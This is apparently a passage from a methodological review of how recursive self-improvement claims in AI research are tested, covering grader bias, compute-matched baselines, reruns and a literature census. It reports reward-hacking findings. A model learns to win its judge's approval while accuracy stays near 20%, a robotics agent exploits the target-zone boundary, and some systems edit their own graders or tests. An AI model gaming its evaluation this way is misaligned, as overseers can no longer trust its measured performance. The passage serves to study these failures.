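Chen and colleagues express this with two quantities. The bias b is the number of points by which the development grader systematically overrates a version. The audit's grader overrates the same version by λb, where λ measures how much of the bias the two graders share. If the audit's other errors average zero, then on average

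audited gain = real gain + λ × (b of the final version − b of the starting version)

Suppose a model that acts as judge overrates the starting version by 2 points and the final version by 14, and the real gain, as a faultless grader would measure it, is 3 points. Luck aside, the development scores show a gain of 15 points. An audit by the same judge (λ = 1) also shows 15, even on tasks the system has never seen. An audit whose grader shares half of the bias shows 9. Adding more audit tasks would only narrow the interval around 9.

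Using a judge from another company does not guarantee a λ of zero. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

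Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. The table shows one of three training runs. The last column is the rise in the share of all answers accepted, which follows from the judges' acceptance rates and the model's accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65 | 91 | 20 |
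| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 | 5 |
| One judge from each family, all accepting | 44 | 55 | 7 |

Because accuracy did not rise, the whole apparent gain is error. These figures imply a λ of about 0.6 for Gemma, 0.25 for Llama and 0.33 for the three-judge panel. A strict panel from three model families would have shown a gain of about 7 points for a model that had not improved. The panel did worse on average over all three training runs, accepting 65% of wrong answers after training.

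Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without step-by-step reasoning. When models reasoned normally and solved 76 to 88% of the problems, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 12 points, because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval did not inflate the judge's scores.

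One remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself and the answers are easy to compare, so it would not help much with an essay or a research plan.

Automatic checks can have exploitable errors too. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted a change only after replays, paired trials and a held-out task. The agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the zone that counted as reaching the target, and the robot never completed its intended task in 123 rounds.

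Developers can support a claim about real quality by regrading a sample of both versions' outputs with a method whose errors are unrelated to the development grader's. The method might be a direct check of the claimed property, or a panel of experts whose level of agreement is known. Showing that a judge is accurate on ordinary outputs is not enough to support the claim, because the search may have shaped the final version's outputs to score well with that judge.

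### Whether self-modification was what helped

An improvement loop uses a lot of computing time. A held-out gain over the starting version does not show that rewriting the system was a better use of that time than something simpler, such as letting the original system try each task several times. Showing that requires a comparison with a baseline that uses the same amount of computing time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task for every method:

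- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original scaffold and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original scaffold, but each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks once per round and rewrites one scaffold for the whole benchmark between rounds.
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

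In one version of the experiment, the methods could use the benchmark's unit tests to guide revisions and choose an answer. In the other, they had to rely on the model's own judgment. The table shows averages over three models.

| Method | Score with unit tests (%) | Solved in any of five attempts, with unit tests (%) | Score without unit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original scaffold | 67.6 | not reported | 68.2 |
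| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 75.5 | 85.6 | 71.8 |

With unit tests, parallel sampling scored 82.0% and harness evolution 69.7%. Much of that 12-point gap arises because parallel sampling submits whichever attempt passes the tests, so it solves a task if any of the five attempts succeeds. The harness evolution score counts single attempts with the chosen scaffold. If harness evolution also gets credit for any success in five attempts, it scores 79.0%, and a 3-point gap on 89 tasks could easily be noise. The experiment provides no evidence that evolving the scaffold beat repeated attempts, but it also does not show that evolution was much worse.

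The comparison also counts only attempts at these 89 tasks. Evolving the scaffold took five rounds, or 445 attempts. If the new scaffold then handled 10,000 other tasks with one attempt each, the search would add about 4% to the number of attempts, whereas parallel sampling would need five attempts for every task. A small lasting gain could therefore be more useful than a larger gain that requires repeated attempts at every task. However, the evolved scaffold would have to work on new tasks, and it gained nothing on average when Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched on one set of tasks and tested on another.

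Simple baselines also do well against programs that evolve solutions to mathematical problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems. Independent random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search method, on four of them. A method that conditions each new attempt on earlier ones matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve beat random sampling on the other five, so its extra components may help on some problems.

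Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. The researchers compared an agent with a fixed scaffold to one that could rewrite its memory, skills and tools while it played, using 25 public games with a limit of 2,000 moves per game.

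| Model | Fixed scaffold | Editable memory | Editable memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

A fully editable scaffold raised the score by 79% with one model and 81% with the other. With Claude Opus 4.8, it did better than the fixed scaffold on 19 games and worse on 4, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The tools seem to explain much of the gain. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra with editable memory had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared symbols on the screen, and it cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

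These results support the claim that an agent can do much better at a game by rewriting its scaffold during play than by only revising its strategy. They do not show that the loop produced a better general agent, because each scaffold was scored on the game it was developed on. Nobody tested whether tools from one game helped in another.

The budget also counted only moves in the game. Agents with fully editable scaffolds made 169 to 260 further calls per game to read, write or run parts of the scaffold. On five longer games from EdgeBench, Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead gave each method 12 hours, including time spent on the scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4. The smaller gains may come from the stricter budget, the different games or the stronger starting scaffolds.

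### Whether the loop would succeed again

Showing that the loop is reliable requires audited reruns of the whole loop, because small early differences can lead to quite different outcomes.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, it tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent beat the starting one on four benchmarks not used in the search, which is good evidence about that agent. Two further full runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Only agents from the first run were tested on the held-out benchmarks, so the results do not show how large a gain the loop usually produces.

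A few reruns leave a lot of uncertainty about the average gain. Suppose three runs produce audited gains of 2, 6 and 10 points. The average is 6, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −4 to 16. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to about 3 to 9.

Developers may care more about how often the loop succeeds than about its average gain. Three successes in three runs would not rule out a success rate as low as 37%, because a loop with that rate would succeed three times in a row about one time in 20. Ten successes in ten runs would rule out rates below about 74% at the same level of confidence, but ten runs would cost about $220,000 at the price of a Darwin Gödel Machine search.

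Picking the rerun with the best audit score would bring selection bias back. Developers can avoid this by reporting every run, or by deciding in advance which one to deploy.

### Whether the system became better at improving itself

Recursive self-improvement means that a system gets better at making further improvements, as well as at its ordinary tasks. Gains that rise from round to round do not by themselves establish this, because both the procedure that proposes improvements and the system it has to improve change between rounds.

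Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. An earlier procedure raises A's score by 0.1, and a later one raises B's by 0.8. The later procedure may be better, or B may be easier to improve. The table shows both explanations.

| Procedure | Starting system | Did the run try this? | Gain if only the starting system matters | Gain if only the procedure matters |
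|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later | B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earlier | B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Later | A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both explanations fit everything that happened in the run and differ only in what they predict for combinations of system state and procedure that nobody tried. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system always determines which procedure works on it, no number of runs of the same kind can separate the explanations. The same problem can hide progress, because gains may shrink as a system nears its highest possible score even while the procedure gets better.

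To fix this, developers can run the earlier and later procedures from identical copies of one system, with the same budget, and audit what each produces. Equal starting scores are not enough, since A and B also had equal scores. In a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent that solves tasks also edits the code, developers could have an early and a late agent each improve a copy of the same third agent.

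*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Its system improves a language model's training data, scaffold and weights, and can also rewrite the components that make those improvements. After one round, the experimenters made two copies of the resulting system, then ran the original improvement procedure on one and the rewritten procedure on the other. The original procedure raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the rewritten one raised it by 7.2. The rewritten procedure's gain was larger on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

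This is direct evidence of a better procedure, at least for that starting system. The two branches then continued for three more rounds and ended with total gains of 20.7 and 26.2 points. The later rounds are harder to interpret because the branches no longer started from the same system. Gains per round also shrank on both branches, from 4.9 to 0.7 points with the original procedure and from 7.2 to 1.4 with rewriting, so there was no sign of accelerating improvement. To show that self-improvement compounds, developers would have to repeat the comparison over several rounds, with both branches starting from the same system each time, and find a growing advantage.

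Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test and could not find a difference. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of their main run and started six new runs from it. In three, that agent also proposed the changes. In the other three, the human-designed agent used in the main run proposed them. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. They call the result inconclusive because the runs varied and each group had only three. The scores also came from the tasks used for selection. A firmer answer would take more runs and a held-out test of every final agent, which they considered too expensive.

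A more common experiment compares a run in which the procedure can change with one in which it stays fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This shows whether letting the procedure change helps over a whole run, but it does not isolate the quality of the later procedure, because the two runs are soon modifying different systems.

### How often studies report this evidence

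Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers run the tests that their claims require. They searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of those, the authors called their own loop or system recursively self-improving. The table covers these 90 studies, except in its last row, which covers the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure.

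| Claim | Studies with related evidence | Studies with the test the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | 90% tested beyond the development tasks, at least in part or without stating the separation | 60% used tasks that had played no part in selection |
| The gain exceeds what the same resources would otherwise buy | 87% had some baseline | 37% matched its budget |
| The loop succeeds repeatedly | 26% reported more than one run | 22% audited at least two runs |
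| The improvement procedure got better | 23 of 26 made a related comparison | 4 of 26 compared earlier and later procedures from the same start on the same budget |

The gap is widest for improvement procedures. Of the 23 studies with a related comparison, 22 found that their own method did better. Four of the 23 met the full standard, and of these, three found the later procedure better and one had mixed results. Another three used the same starting point but did not state a matched budget, seven compared a changing procedure with a fixed one, and nine tested something else, such as whether updating the grader helps.

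Grader error is also a concern in these studies. In 34 of the 90, the signal that guided the search included judgments by the system itself or by another model. In 14, the system changed its own grader, criteria or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

The census probably makes the field look better than it is. A language model produced the initial codes from each paper's full text. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's codes, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Among the 22 sampled studies that called their own loop recursively self-improving, the settled codes show 45% with tests on tasks not used for selection, rather than 60%, and 14% with audited reruns, rather than 22%.

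The sample is small, so these lower figures are imprecise. For all 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, the 95% interval is 26 to 59% for tests on unused tasks and 5 to 31% for audited reruns. The two codings also agreed much less often on whether tasks were unused (67% of studies) than on whether reruns had been audited (97%). The shortage of audited reruns is therefore the firmer finding. An independent coder separately checked the comparisons of improvement procedures, but nobody individually checked most of the other codes outside the sample.

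The search also missed similar work that does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". As a partial check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known self-improvement studies, 18 of them from outside the search. Nine tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, five audited reruns and four had a matched-budget baseline. These counts show only what researchers reported, not how many of the systems would have passed the missing tests.
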